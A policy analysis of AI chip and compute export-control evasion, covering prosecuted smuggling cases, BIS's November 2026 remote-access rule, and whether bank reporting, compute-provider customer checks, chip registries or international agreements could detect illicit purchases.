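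EconoTimes reports that two accounts at Taiwan's Taishin Bank are frozen in connection with Sun's case. Taiwan has also brought its own prosecution, in which Keelung prosecutors indicted nine people in August 2026 and alleged that 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips had entered China.

### Megaspeed and the government's own monitoring

The Commerce Department identified suspicious activity involving Singapore-based Megaspeed through its own monitoring and opened an investigation in 2024, according to its joint statement with the Department of Justice (2026). In May 2025, Commerce asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. The next month, Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list, and American and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

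The handling of the inquiry is in dispute. Commerce stopped it after Nvidia's lawyer intervened, according to a New York Times account cited in Stanciuc's *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in* (2026). The two departments say some public reporting is inaccurate, and House Democrats have asked for the records. As of 11 November 2026, nobody had reported charges against Megaspeed or Nvidia, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026).

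The joint statement does not specify which goods Megaspeed bought, what it paid or who supplied the money, so it is impossible to judge what Megaspeed's banks could have seen. It does show that investigators asked Nvidia for sales records. That request gave Nvidia a reason to stop selling to Megaspeed months before any charge or public sanction. Nvidia's "no sell" list would also be useful to banks, but they have no general right to see a private company's list.

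Grunewald and Fist report that Singapore has also pursued its own fraud case, arresting three people suspected of diverting AI servers worth $390 million.

The Justice Department reports 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations under the current administration, involving "billions of dollars' worth" of goods. It does not credit a bank with alerting the authorities in any of the cases described here, but it does not always say who did. As with weapons procurement, the published cases do not include smugglers who were never caught.

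BIS had little capacity to look for such people itself. Grunewald and Fist found that it had only six export control officers for East, South and Southeast Asia. Congress has since raised BIS's budget by 23 percent, with several million dollars set aside for semiconductor enforcement.

### Renting the chips instead

A Chinese company can train an AI model on chips it doesn't own. It can rent them from a data centre in Malaysia, for example, and send its data and instructions over the internet. The chips never enter China, so the company doesn't need a front company to receive a shipment.

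| | Buying chips | Renting compute |
|---|---|---|
| What crosses the border | Servers | Data and instructions |
| Usual payments | A few large transfers | Monthly bills or prepaid credit |
| Main documents | Invoice, shipping papers, sometimes a licence | Rental contract and usage bills |
| Best evidence of the user | An inspection of the site | The data centre's access logs |
| What happens after discovery | The chips have often gone | The data centre can cut off access |

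For years, US law did not restrict much of this business. The 2023 rule restricted the sale of chips to Chinese-owned companies abroad, but a data centre with different owners could buy chips and rent them to Chinese customers. When BIS restated that rule in May 2026, it did not require genuine data-centre operators to stop using chips they already had (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items*, 2026). In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to pass the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would put remote access expressly under export controls.

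The November rule came before any such law. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule's purpose is to prevent companies from using rented computing to get around the chip restrictions. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, which is unusual for an export control.

The rule still restricts access to compute by controlling the supply of chips. A supplier needs a licence if it knows the chips will go into a data centre that provides more than the permitted amount of compute to companies from the embargoed countries. The requirement also applies if the data centre buys the chips for another purpose and later starts using them this way.

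Data centres that already serve such customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. If they continue without one, they may face export restrictions. A payment from a Chinese company to a Malaysian data centre may therefore be lawful in December and part of a violation in March, even if the amount, names and description stay the same. Older payments are also uncertain evidence of wrongdoing, because Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's claims about the legality of earlier rentals "contestable".

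### What a rental payment would show

Suppose an AI company in Shenzhen has a subsidiary in Singapore that rents 800 H100s in Malaysia. If each chip costs $2 an hour and runs all the time, the bill is about $1.2 million a month. Buying the same number of chips in 100 servers would cost about $28 million at the price in the EarthMade case. Each rental payment is smaller, but the payments continue for as long as the company uses the chips, so a bank has several chances to notice them.

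The payment message would show a Singapore company paying a Malaysian one. If a detailed invoice added the type of chip and the number of hours, an analyst could calculate that 800 H100s exceed the limit. The amount alone is not enough, because $1.2 million could also pay for storage, ordinary web hosting or a different number of newer chips.

Even an accurate invoice leaves out facts that determine whether the rental is legal. The bank would need to know that the Singapore company has a Chinese parent and whether the data centre has a licence. It might also need to know what the chips are used for, since commercial recommender systems, which suggest videos or products to users, may qualify for an exemption. The bank could not always tell this from the bill, which can be the same for a month of work on a recommender system as for a month of training a language model.

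The limit also appears to apply to all customers from the embargoed countries combined, rather than to each one. A customer that rents 300 H100s might therefore put a data centre over the limit if two other such customers already rent 250 each. The customer's bank would see only its own client's payments. The data centre's bank could see payments from all three, but it would have to find out where each customer's parent company has its headquarters.

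The payer may not be the user either. A Singapore reseller could rent a large block of chips and divide it among customers, or a Chinese company could buy computing time through a broker. The data-centre operator can check who logs in and from where, and Morrison Foerster recommends that operators keep records of this. Users can disguise their location, but login records are still more useful than bank statements for identifying them.

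A bank that lends money to build a data centre usually learns much more about who will use it than a bank that only handles its payments. The rent will repay the loan, so the lender normally wants to know who has agreed to rent the capacity, for how long and at what price. If most of a new Malaysian data centre's income will come from one Chinese customer, the lender may learn this before anyone installs the chips.

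## Could duties on banks flag illicit purchases of chips or compute?

Banks could probably flag some illicit purchases of AI servers, because the payments are large and most new servers come from a few sellers. They would do worse with rented compute, since a cloud company may sell AI training and ordinary web hosting under the same name. A payment alone would seldom show that a purchase was illegal, because legality depends on where the chips are and who uses them.

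A government could ask banks to screen payments against a list of barred buyers, to report payments that match red flags, or to report every large payment to known sellers of AI servers or compute. The first two would extend what US banks already do for controlled goods in general, while the third would be new to this trade.

### Screening for barred buyers

Screening requires the least knowledge from a bank. The bank checks the names in the payment message, preferably along with addresses and owners, against a list that the government supplies. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already wants banks to check several lists in real time, including the Unverified List, according to Orrick's *Financial Institutions Face Greater Export Controls Compliance Risk Under New BIS Guidance* (2024). The Unverified List names foreign companies that BIS tried but failed to verify, so a company can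 appear on it before anyone has proved a violation.

The chip rules bar a class of buyers, which includes every company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China. Nobody could list them all, and people register new ones every day. A list could only name the companies that someone already suspects. It would also have to allow for the Chinese buyers that BIS has licensed.

None of the public accounts of the Hao Global, EarthMade, ALX or Janford cases mentions a payer that was on a US list at the time, so screening payers against those lists would probably have missed the purchases. Better ownership records might have helped a little. According to The Wire China, a company called Fortune Global wired $1.5 million to Hao Global, the dormant Texas company, on 15 January 2025. Reporters found filings by one of Fortune Global's suppliers that described Fortune Global as a subsidiary of another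 company, Shengda. Even if Shengda had been on a list, a bank would have needed to know about that relationship to flag the payment.

Screening would have had a better chance with Megaspeed, the Singapore company that Nvidia stopped supplying in June 2025. If Nvidia had given the name to the government, and the government had passed it on to banks, a bank could have questioned Megaspeed's next payment to a different supplier. But a company can end up on a private "no sell" list because its paperwork is poor or a rival has accused it of wrongdoing. It would need a way to challenge the listing before banks began to refuse its payments.

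### Reporting red flags

Red flags can reveal a buyer that isn't on any watchlist. To spot them, the bank has to know its customer's normal business and notice when payments stop fitting it. Most of the information it needs comes from the customer and the bank's own records.

Hao Global's bank could have noticed something odd without knowing anything about AI hardware. Two days after the $1.5 million arrived from Fortune Global, Hao Global's owner paid the same amount to Lenovo, the computer manufacturer. It was the deposit on a $55.6 million order for 300 Nvidia baseboards, which are circuit boards carrying eight chips each. Money that leaves an account almost as soon as it arrives, in the same amount, is a familiar sign of laundering.

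EarthMade's bank could have asked why Malaysian shipping companies were paying for servers. Global Trade Review's *US deepens banks’ role in detecting export control violations* reports that the official guidance includes a related warning sign, a logistics company named as the recipient of the goods. Janford's bank could have asked why a property company was buying computer hardware. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) reports that the Janford group exported 400 A100s, an older Nvidia chip, before agents stopped a shipment of 50 H200s.

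Red flags might therefore have produced alerts in at least three of the prosecuted cases, each time at the middleman's own bank. They would have been much less useful against the Southeast Asian company that bought $2.5 billion of Super Micro servers, because a large technology company paying a server manufacturer looks normal.

Red flags are easy to choose after reading an indictment. Lawful computer resellers also pass customers' deposits on to manufacturers, sometimes within days, and nobody has published a count of how many would match the Hao Global pattern. A smuggler who knows about the red flag can avoid it by keeping the money for three weeks and sending it on in different amounts.

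Experienced people disagree about how much to expect from banks. Chantry, a former trade compliance executive at HSBC, told Global Trade Review that most of the signs should already be part of banks' risk models and reviews. Kellerman, in *Chasing the Smugglers*, calls reliance on banks to detect export violations "a problematic mechanism", noting for example that the US form for reporting suspicious transactions had no box for export controls until recently. That was easy to fix, but the number of false alarms is a harder problem that would remain even if every bank took the job seriously.

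### How many alerts would be right?

The share of alerts that are right depends on three numbers. The prevalence, *p*, is the share of payments that are illicit. The detection rate, *d*, is the share of illicit payments that set off an alert, and the false-alarm rate, *f*, is the share of lawful payments that do so. The share of alerts that are right is then:

*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

The numerator is the number of true alerts, and the denominator is the number of all alerts, true and false. Banks often report that 95 percent of their name-screening alerts turn out to be wrong, but that share of alerts is not the same as *f*.

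Suppose a test detects 60 percent of illicit payments and wrongly flags 1 percent of lawful ones. The table shows its results for a million payments of all kinds and for 5,000 large payments to server sellers. All the figures are invented.

| | All payments | Large payments to server sellers |
|---|---|---|
| Payments tested | 1,000,000 | 5,000 |
| Illicit payments among them | 100 | 50 |
| True alerts | 60 | 30 |
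| False alerts | about 10,000 | about 50 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 0.6% | 38% |
| Illicit payments missed, out of 100 | 40 | 70 |

In the first column, there are almost 10,000 lawful payments for every illicit one, so even a 1 percent false-alarm rate produces about 100 false alerts for each illicit payment. Better detection hardly helps, because even if the test caught all 100 illicit payments, only 1 percent of its alerts would be correct. Reducing false alarms would help more, but for half the alerts to be correct, the test could flag only about one lawful payment in 17,000. Red flags such as a new company or a poor website are far less precise than that.

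An alert multiplies the odds that a payment is illicit by *d*/*f*, which is 60 in both columns. Odds of 1 to 9,999 become about 1 to 167, while odds of 1 to 99 become about 1 to 1.65, or a probability of 38 percent. The second result is better only because illicit payments are more common among the payments being checked.

The test is not applied to half of the illicit payments, such as small deposits and payments to resellers that are not on the list, and it misses 20 of the other 50. But an investigative team could properly examine 80 alerts and not 10,000, so 30 illicit payments flagged among 80 alerts are more useful than 60 among 10,000.

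The 38 percent figure is probably too high, because it depends on the false-alarm rate staying the same in the smaller group. Many lawful buyers of AI servers are new companies with foreign investors and sudden large payments. If the test flagged 5 percent of lawful buyers instead of 1 percent, only about 11 percent of alerts would be correct.

Illicit purchases may be more common than the example assumes. Nvidia reported about $115 billion of data-centre revenue for the fiscal year that ended in January 2025. If smugglers moved 140,000 chips in 2024, Grunewald and Fist's median estimate, those chips cost very roughly 3 percent of that sum. With their lowest figure, 10,000 chips, the share would be 0.2 or 0.3 percent. These are shares of money rather than of the number of payments, but they suggest that 1 percent is a reasonable guess. Much of the lawful spending comes from a few very large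 cloud companies, and leaving those out would raise the share of illicit purchases among the remaining buyers.

### Reporting every large payment to a seller

Under the third design, a bank would report any payment above a set amount that goes to a company on an official list of sellers. The bank would need only the recipient's name and the amount, and wouldn't have to decide whether the payment was suspicious. The government would supply the list and the threshold, and would have to work out which reports matter.

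US authorities have used blanket reporting elsewhere. American Banker's *Banks effectively deputized in Trump's immigration fight* describes an order that required banks and money transmitters in two Minnesota counties to report every transfer abroad of $3,000 or more. That order applied to payments based on where they were made and whether they went abroad, while an order for AI servers would apply based on who received the payment.

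Under this duty, banks in the invented example would report all 5,000 large payments to the government, including all 50 illicit ones. Only 1 percent of the reports would concern anything illegal, so a report would not be a warning by itself, but an official could analyze reports from many banks together. If a new company bought servers from three manufacturers and paid through a different bank each time, the official would see all three purchases, while each bank would see only one.

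The threshold should follow the price of a server. US prosecutors have described a Thai order from October 2023 that works out at about $227,000 per server, and EarthMade's 27 servers cost about $280,000 each. Hao Global's order of January 2025 comes to about $185,000 for each eight-chip board, without the rest of the server. At these prices, a threshold of $1 million would cover purchases of roughly four servers or more. Servers with newer chips cost more, so the threshold would need to rise as server prices did.

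A $1 million threshold would have caught Hao Global's $1.5 million deposit, but a $5 million threshold would have missed it. Hao Global and Lenovo agreed to split the $55.6 million order into three transactions, which would still have averaged more than $18 million each. To stay under $1 million, Hao Global would have needed at least 56 payments, which would itself have looked strange. A network with a dozen front companies could divide its orders more discreetly.

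The list of sellers matters as much as the threshold. If the list had named only manufacturers, officials would have seen EarthMade, a computer business, paying its suppliers, but missed the odd part, the $176 million that shipping companies paid EarthMade. The list would have to include small resellers, and somebody would have to keep finding new ones. Manufacturers could name their direct distributors, but they may not know who buys from those distributors.

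Payments for the $2.5 billion of Super Micro servers passed through New York, so this duty would have alerted the government to them. Officials could have compared the total with the buyer's data-centre space. Super Micro also knew the total, but the insiders who allegedly worked around its compliance staff could not have interfered with a bank's reports.

The same duty would work badly for compute, because many large payments to cloud companies are for storage and web hosting. Reports on payments to data centres that rent out only AI chips would be more useful, though officials would still have to work out which customers count towards BIS's new limit.

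### What the goods make easier and harder

AI servers are easier to trace through bank payments than most weapons parts. Li Fangwei's alleged dollar payments for missile materials averaged about $52,000, which would buy less than a quarter of one server at the 2023 price. A thousand chips, or 125 servers, would cost roughly $28 million to $35 million at the prices in the Thai and EarthMade cases. A weapons workshop can also buy a few parts at a time over several years, while a company training a large model needs many chips running at the same time.

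When only a few companies make a product, that mainly helps the companies themselves detect illicit purchases, because they can compare orders. It helps a bank only if somebody tells the bank which companies sell the goods. Fewer than ten companies made the pressure transducers that Iran wanted, and that did not help the banks that handled the payments.

A bank may have its best chance to flag an illicit purchase when the buyer pays a deposit, as often happens with large orders. Weapons investigators have usually studied payments long after the parts arrived. But a buyer of AI servers may pay weeks or months before delivery, so a quick report on the deposit could arrive before the servers ship. A US bank normally has 30 days to file a suspicious activity report, which could use up much of the time before delivery.

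A bank can also learn little about the size of an order from the deposit. Hao Global's deposit was less than 3 percent of the price, so a bank that saw only this payment would have seen $1.5 million going toward computer equipment, without knowing that the order was for about 2,400 controlled chips.

Resale makes it harder for banks to connect a payment to smuggling. A data centre might honestly buy 100 servers and sell them a year later to a local trader, who sends them to China. The payment to the manufacturer was lawful, and the later payment went to a trader that no list of sellers would include. If the servers are leased, a finance company buys them and the user pays it monthly, so the manufacturer's bank sees only the finance company's name.

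Lawful demand is the largest obstacle because it makes a $30 million order for AI servers routine, whereas an order that size for pressure transducers would surprise everyone in that trade. Bank monitoring is therefore most likely to work when an unfamiliar company buys new servers directly from a manufacturer or its main distributors. It is unlikely to work once the servers have been resold.

### Who else can see the purchase

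One server order, supposedly for a business in Thailand, shows what a seller can notice. According to the Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*, Tommy Shad English of Atlanta ordered 750 servers from a California hardware company for about $170 million and certified that they were not going to China. In January 2024 he transferred more than $20 million as part payment.

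The seller became suspicious during an email exchange about a compliance review, in which English asked it to add two associates, Stanley Yi Zheng and Matthew Kelly. The seller replied that Zheng's company was in China and that it was "odd" nobody from the Thai business was copied in. The chip maker then tried and failed to verify the Thai user, and the sale fell through. English's bank could have seen the $20 million leave, but the seller had the emails and the certificate. All three men are awaiting trial, and the charges remain allegations.

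Nvidia presented the outcome as proof that its checks work, saying in CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* that the would-be smugglers "did not receive GPUs from us." That attempt did fail, but in April 2024 English allegedly returned to the same seller with a second Thai company and an order for 500 more servers. That attempt also failed, and the arrests came almost two years later. A seller that refuses an order protects itself, but the buyer can still try another seller unless other sellers or the government learn of the refusal.

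| Observer | What it can see | What it usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer's bank | Where the money came from, who owns the buyer, what else it pays for | The exact goods and where they end up |
| Chip maker | Orders from server companies and large customers | Later resales |
| Server maker or distributor | Model, quantity, declared user and delivery address | Who funded the buyer |
| Cloud company | Chips used, hours and login locations | The user behind a reseller |
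| Customs | The declared contents and destination, and the goods if it opens the boxes | Who paid, and what happens after arrival |

BIS accepts that "exporters generally have more information" than banks about export restrictions (quoted in Clifford Chance, 2024). The seller of an AI server knows what a payment is for and can refuse to deliver. If a government could impose a new duty on only one of these groups, sellers would be the obvious choice.

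But sellers also earn much more from a sale than a bank earns from a transfer. Grunewald and Fist argue that US law encourages chip companies to do only the minimum, because a company commits a crime only if it breaks the rules wilfully. BIS can impose civil penalties without proving knowledge, but is reportedly reluctant to. Grunewald and Fist conclude that chip companies often don't know where their products end up, even though they have the money to find out and are well placed to do so. They want chip companies and distributors to carry out stronger checks, demand the same of the firms they supply, and report these steps to BIS.

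Visits to the buyer can also fail, as the alleged use of dummy servers in the Super Micro case suggests. EconoTimes reports that Super Micro's compliance team counted 2,107 servers, and that the broker Willy Sun allegedly answered questions while posing as an assistant at the buyer's law firm. A bank's record of the buyer's electricity payments would be harder to fake.

Customs officers could have exposed some of the schemes, including Hao Global's mislabelled shipments, by opening a box. But they can open only a small share of boxes, and they need a reason to choose one. A report of a large payment from an unlikely buyer could give them that reason if it reached customs before the goods left.

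### Customer checks by compute providers

Data centres and cloud companies can monitor rented compute much better than banks can. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed that the US government require these companies to identify customers who use very large amounts of computing power. They borrowed the idea from banks' customer checks and cited the FATF as the model for international standards.

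Egan and Heim's trigger is the total number of calculations a customer buys. Cloud companies already bill by the chip-hour, so they can convert a bill into calculations without looking at the customer's code or data. Egan and Heim suggested starting at roughly the level used to train GPT-4, which would have caught only a handful of models in 2023. They wanted the threshold reviewed regularly because they found that training requirements were doubling every six to 12 months. At that rate, requirements would have grown by a factor of about nine to 80 by December 2026, and an unchanged threshold would now catch many ordinary projects.

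Above the threshold, the provider would verify the customer's registration, directors and beneficial owners, ask what the computing is for, and identify anyone who sublets it. It would watch for use that does not fit the stated purpose. It would also report customers who match a high-risk profile, such as those who connect from a country of concern, exchange large amounts of data with one, or cannot explain their funding.

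A customer's stated purpose for using compute is hard to verify, and some services encrypt customers' work so that the provider cannot see it. Egan and Heim suggest relying on the type of chips, how they are connected and how long they run, since training a model and running a finished one tend to need different arrangements. The provider can learn more from these details than a bank can from an invoice, without reading customers' data.

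Customers who break the rules on compute can lose access at once, unlike buyers of smuggled chips. A government can also control the largest projects without forbidding all use by Chinese companies. Egan and Heim advised against a complete ban because they thought it would cost US cloud companies business and push Chinese customers towards other suppliers.

Rules for monitoring compute could repeat the failures of bank reporting. From 1972 to 1985, US regulators did not enforce the reporting rules in the Bank Secrecy Act, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after regulators fined the Bank of Boston $500,000 in 1985, but so did customers' efforts to avoid it. People had learned to split cash into amounts below the $10,000 reporting threshold. A developer could similarly split a training project among several accounts or cloud companies. A cloud provider can look for duplicate customers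 on its own system, but US competition law may limit what it can tell its rivals.

Payment records would help most with customers who split their rentals among several providers. If a Singapore company rented chips from five providers, each might see a medium-sized customer, but the company's bank would see the payments to all five. The bank could report this to the authorities without breaking any rule about cooperation between competitors. The company could also use five banks, but it would then have to explain the source of its money to each one.

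The US government has taken up parts of the idea. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring cloud companies to identify their foreign customers. According to Fenwick's *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*, the rule would also require providers and resellers to report foreign transactions that could help train large AI models for malicious cyber activity. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted.

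The November 2026 export rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), went further in one respect. It requires data centres and chip exporters to investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect ownership or control from China and the other countries it covers. BIS had held since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

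The rule measures the speed of the chips a data centre provides, while Egan and Heim would measure the total computing a customer does. Their threshold would treat renting 400 H100s for a year the same as renting 4,800 for a month, because both provide the same amount of computing. The BIS limit is about 760 H100s, so 4,800 chips are more than six times the limit, while 400 are acceptable if the data centre has no other customers from those countries. A developer willing to wait could therefore do a good deal of training below the limit.

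Ownership matters more than use under this rule, and a bank can provide evidence of ownership. If a Singapore company receives money from Shenzhen shortly before each month's cloud bill, it may well have a Chinese parent. The transfers could also be a loan or payment for the company's products, so the bank or the data centre would have to ask what they were for.

### Registries and location checks

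A chip registry would record who owns each controlled chip and where it should be. As a step towards one, Grunewald and Fist propose that companies notify BIS of every export, re-export and change of ownership of a controlled AI chip. They think BIS could require this under its existing powers. An official could then see how many chips a company had bought from all its suppliers and visit the place where the chips were supposed to be.

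Smugglers would not report the final sale to China, so the registry would show the last declared owner. It would also contain false declarations like those in the Thai case. Hao Global bought its chips inside the United States and the export papers were false, so a system that begins at the border might not have recorded the chips.

Payment records would provide an independent check on the registry. If the registry named a Malaysian data centre as the buyer but a shipping company had paid, an official would have a specific discrepancy to investigate. A large payment to a server seller with no matching registry entry might reveal an undeclared sale. Automatic matching would only work if the payment carried an order or registration number, which ordinary payment messages do not require. Without one, staff would have to match names, dates and amounts, and could easily miss an order paid in instalments.

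In one kind of location check, a trusted computer sends a chip a message, and the chip answers with a code that only it can produce. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the answer returns within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be less than about 1,000 kilometres away. If the trusted computer is in Singapore, a chip in Malaysia could pass this test, but one in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, could not.

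Grunewald and Fist recommend that chip designers add this kind of feature in software, and that BIS make regular proof of location a condition of some export licences. In *AI Chip Smuggling*, Kozlowskyj (2026) describes the Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress that would require tracking technology to be built into the chips. A working check would have exposed the dummy servers in the Super Micro case, since a replica cannot answer a coded message.

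Checking the location of chips would not detect forbidden rentals. A chip in Malaysia passes the test whether its user is in Kuala Lumpur or Shenzhen, so customer checks would still be needed to identify the user. An owner can also disconnect a chip and say it is broken or in storage. One unresponsive chip is weak evidence, but if 800 chips from the same order stopped responding in the same month, investigators would have a company's name and a date. They could then ask the company's bank who paid for the chips, and banks have answered that kind of question well.

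## How could such duties become international, and what would they cost?

Governments would have to agree on which AI chip purchases to forbid before banks in different countries could share a duty to report them, and so far they haven't. FATF Recommendation 7 rests on Security Council resolutions that bind every UN member, and the Council has adopted nothing comparable on AI. Governments could create a common rule through the Security Council, the FATF, a new AI agreement or a smaller group of willing countries. Only the smaller group could act without China's consent, but it would also get the least information from Chinese banks.

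### What governments have agreed so far

The Security Council held its first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI on 23 September 2026, according to NYU Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). France, which chaired the meeting, argued that AI makes dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to obtain, which would bring it within the Council's responsibilities. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that such talks "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", while China took the opposite position.

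The Security Council must find a threat to peace under Article 39 of the UN Charter before it can impose sanctions. NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired*, published two weeks before the meeting, says that how AI bears on this test has not been fully worked out, and that the permanent members disagree too much to create even a dedicated AI body. In a speech on 24 November that put no obligation on any government, Secretary-General António Guterres urged the Council to work toward a multilateral framework for AI risk with independent oversight (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

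The General Assembly is just as divided. In late November one of its committees approved a draft on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, over American and European objections, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Russia wrote the draft, which excludes military uses, and North Korea co-sponsored it, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026). The full Assembly will consider the draft in December, but Assembly resolutions on such matters are not binding.

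The United States and China agreed at a summit in September to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, according to Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). In November the US Treasury secretary announced that a wider dialogue had begun (Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026)). Neither government has publicly promised to limit its purchases of chips. The Council of Europe's AI treaty, opened for signature in 2024, covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law but does not restrict who may buy chips.

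### Who has proposed watching the money

Very few people have proposed financial monitoring for an AI agreement, and nobody appears to have worked it out in detail. The clearest proposal is a short passage in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024). The paper lists financial intelligence as one of ten ways to detect secret data centres or training runs. Governments could require banks to flag large or unusual purchases of AI hardware and monitor payments to known chip makers, then compare the results with customs records.

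As a precedent, Wasil and colleagues cite a bank's suspicious activity report from the early 2010s that led investigators to an international bribery scheme and more than $100 million in seizures. The case shows that one report can open a large investigation, but paying a bribe is itself a crime, while paying for AI servers is normally lawful. Wasil and colleagues also acknowledge that a buyer could hide behind shell companies.

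They also count financial intelligence among the methods a country can use without a suspect's cooperation, which is only partly true. American officials can study payments that pass through New York, but they would need China's help to see yuan payments between Chinese companies.

Other proposals mention finance briefly. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by UN advisers, cites the duties of financial institutions as a precedent for making private companies check compliance. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) lists "freezing financial flows" among possible emergency responses, alongside halting the deployment of a model. Neither gives banks a working procedure. An online forum post, *AML for AI as a verification mechanism*, takes its name from anti-money-laundering rules but proposes using mostly public records, such as building permits and job advertisements.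 Its author calls the idea "very raw".

Egan and Heim used the FATF as a model for international cooperation on compute, with the duties falling on cloud companies. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), countries could align their rules this way without a formal treaty, but the duties wouldn't cover organisations that run their own chips, because they don't go through a cloud company. Bank reports would help a little here, because these organisations still had to pay for the chips.

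People who draft AI treaties have mostly chosen to count chips rather than track payments. If Anyone Builds It's *AI Chip Production Monitoring*, a draft treaty article with notes, proposes monitoring chip factories because so few exist. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, and the Dutch company ASML makes all of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print them. Inspectors at the factories could count every chip directly instead of inferring the number from invoices, as bank analysts would have to.

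No government or scholar seems to have published a detailed objection to bank duties in an AI agreement, probably because so little has been proposed. The United States objects to global governance of AI in general.

### Four routes to a common rule

| Route | Who could stop it | What would define a forbidden purchase | How the definition would change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security Council resolution | Any of the five permanent members | A list of names, or a ban on certain activities | A new resolution, or a committee decision for names |
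| FATF amendment | Any member that refuses to join the consensus | Probably each country's own export laws | Each country changes its own law |
| Financial annex to an AI agreement | Any country the agreement can't work without | Limits on chips or compute, and perhaps approved buyers | A technical body, if the agreement creates one |
| Common rules among willing countries | No outsider, though any country can stay out | A shared list of goods, sellers and suspected buyers | Members agree on a new list |

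A Security Council resolution would have the widest legal reach. It would need nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States. The Council could then order a freeze on named AI developers, but permanent members would presumably protect their own companies, both in the vote and later in the committee that keeps the list of developers.

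A resolution modelled on Resolution 1540 might be easier to pass because it could leave governments' own programmes alone. It might require every country to stop criminal groups and other non-state actors from acquiring large amounts of compute, and to outlaw financing for such acquisitions. Banks would still have to work out who was behind a company and what it wanted the compute for.

Even a successful resolution would not automatically bring AI into FATF evaluations. Recommendation 7 covers freezes connected with weapons of mass destruction, so the FATF would probably have to amend it or write a new recommendation. Such changes can be slow. In June 2026 the FATF updated Recommendation 6, on terrorist financing, to reflect Resolutions 2664 and 2761, which protect humanitarian aid from asset freezes (Plenitude Consulting's *FATF Publishes Outcomes from June 2026 Plenary* (2026)). The Council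 had adopted Resolution 2664 three and a half years earlier.

The FATF could amend its standards without a Security Council decision. Its mandate lets it respond to new threats to the integrity of the financial system, and take on other tasks its members agree to if it has a particular contribution to make. A company that buys forbidden chips with legally obtained money hardly threatens the financial system, so members would have to read the mandate broadly, or change it, as they did before taking up weapons financing.

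A working group would draft the amendment, and the plenary, which normally meets three times a year, would have to adopt it by consensus. Countries would then need time to change their laws. When the FATF revised its rules on payment information in 2025, for example, it gave countries until the end of 2030.

The smallest useful change would be for the FATF to add export-control evasion to its list of crimes whose proceeds are covered by money-laundering rules, as it did with tax crimes in 2012. Banks already have to report suspected proceeds of listed crimes, so they could use their existing systems. Each country would keep its own list of controlled goods. China might even see some benefit, because it has its own export controls on rare earths.

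But this change would mainly catch smugglers' earnings. The buyer's money is usually clean before the smuggler receives it, so a bank might have nothing to report when the buyer pays a deposit. A Chinese bank would also have little reason to treat a purchase as criminal if Chinese law allowed it.

**A financial annex to an AI agreement** could define the forbidden purchase much more precisely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit AI training and track chips to verify the limits. Its governing council could call for sanctions. An annex could require banks to report any payment over a set amount that goes to a registered seller of AI servers, and say which foreign officials may see the reports.

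*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a related idea, in which members keep a shared list of countries subject to chip export controls. The rules could forbid sales to listed countries or allow sales only to approved ones. An approved list would be easier for a bank to use because a new front company would not be on it, but it would also delay honest new buyers.

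The definition would go out of date unless somebody could change it without renegotiating the whole agreement. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a simplified procedure for changing its lists of chemicals. After attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England, in March 2018, its members agreed in November 2019 to add such agents. The change took effect in June 2020, more than two years after the attack, which is a long time in the chip market. A limit on total computing power would stay useful longer than a list of chip models, but would also need regular review.

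A country with enough chips could block this route by staying out, because its absence would make the agreement pointless. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) raises the problem of getting commitments from every state that hosts large-scale compute, since any of them could misuse that compute or rent it to a party that had promised not to misuse it. For example, the United States and China might limit their own data centres while a third country rented capacity to both. Bank reports would help only if the third country or the renters' countries also required them.

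**Common rules among willing countries** could start soonest. Each government would impose a similar reporting duty and agree to exchange names and reports with the others. The Trump administration opposes frameworks from international governing bodies, but it is talking to allies about coordinated responses to some national security threats, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026).

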